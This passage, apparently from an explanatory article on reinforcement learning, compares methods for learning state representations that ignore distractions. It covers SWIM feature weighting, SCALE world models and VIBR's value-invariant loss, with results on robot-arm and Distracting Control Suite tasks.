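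This penalty could itself cause over-invariance. If the network can predict the actions from the current state alone, it does not need the changes, and all the weights shrink to zero whether or not the features matter. SWIM therefore also requires the real changes to explain the action better than changes that end in a state from another example. The final weights define the target distances for training a world model with SCALE. On five simulated robot-arm tasks, planning improved compared with using equal weights.

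SWIM keeps the features separate only while it learns the weights. The finished encoder has the weighting built in, so a person who later decides the book matters needs a new encoder. The weights also reflect what the recorded actions changed, not which object this person cares about.

When it is unclear whether a feature matters, keeping it may do little harm. In SCALE's tests, Hu and colleagues replaced their hand-picked features with the full simulator state, including velocities and redundant measurements. Average success changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons and rose by 2.6 points in the eighth. The extra features described the robot and its objects, so the result may not extend to a lamp or a video on the wall.

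### Requiring only the value to be invariant

Another possible remedy is VIBR, the method of Dupuis and colleagues, which requires only the predictions to agree between views. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the mug's error and the lamp's brightness. If the mug is 15 centimetres out of place, the embedding is (15, 5) with the lamp on and (15, 0) with the lamp off. An invariant encoder would have to remove the second number. If only the predicted value has to match, the last layer can use weights (−1, 0) and return −15 in both cases. The embedding still contains the brightness if a later task needs it, although training doesn't guarantee that it will stay there.

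VIBR's prediction is Q(x, a), the future reward an agent expects after taking action a in view x. Training compares two views of the same moment and requires

Q(x, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(x′ₙₑₓₜ, aₙₑₓₜ)

where x comes from one view and x′ₙₑₓₜ is the next frame in either the same view or the other one. With two views there are four combinations, each with its own squared error. The loss is the average of the four errors plus β times their variance. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as 2, 2, 2 and 2, but a variance of 3 instead of 0. The variance term penalises a network that does well on most combinations and badly on one.

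The team trained agents on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with one clean view and one moderately distracting view. Across all test conditions, VIBR scored 65% higher than Deep Bisimulation for Control, the best of the rival methods, which learned from the same views. A rival that simply forced the embeddings of the two views to match failed completely. Without distractions, VIBR and its rivals performed about equally well. Much of the benefit came from training on all four combinations, since VIBR with β set to zero already did much better than its base method.

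The experiments support using the weaker requirement for control, but they don't show that it prevents over-invariance. Dupuis and colleagues didn't check which details each embedding had kept. They suspect that the rival methods did worse because learning an invariant embedding interfered with learning the task.

VIBR's tests had no goal images. One could extend the method with a network that takes the scene and the goal photo together and is trained to give the same value for different photos of the same goal. The choice of photos would then determine what the network ignores. If the photos show the mug in one place and the book in several, the network learns that the book's position doesn't matter, even if a person wants the book at 10 centimetres.
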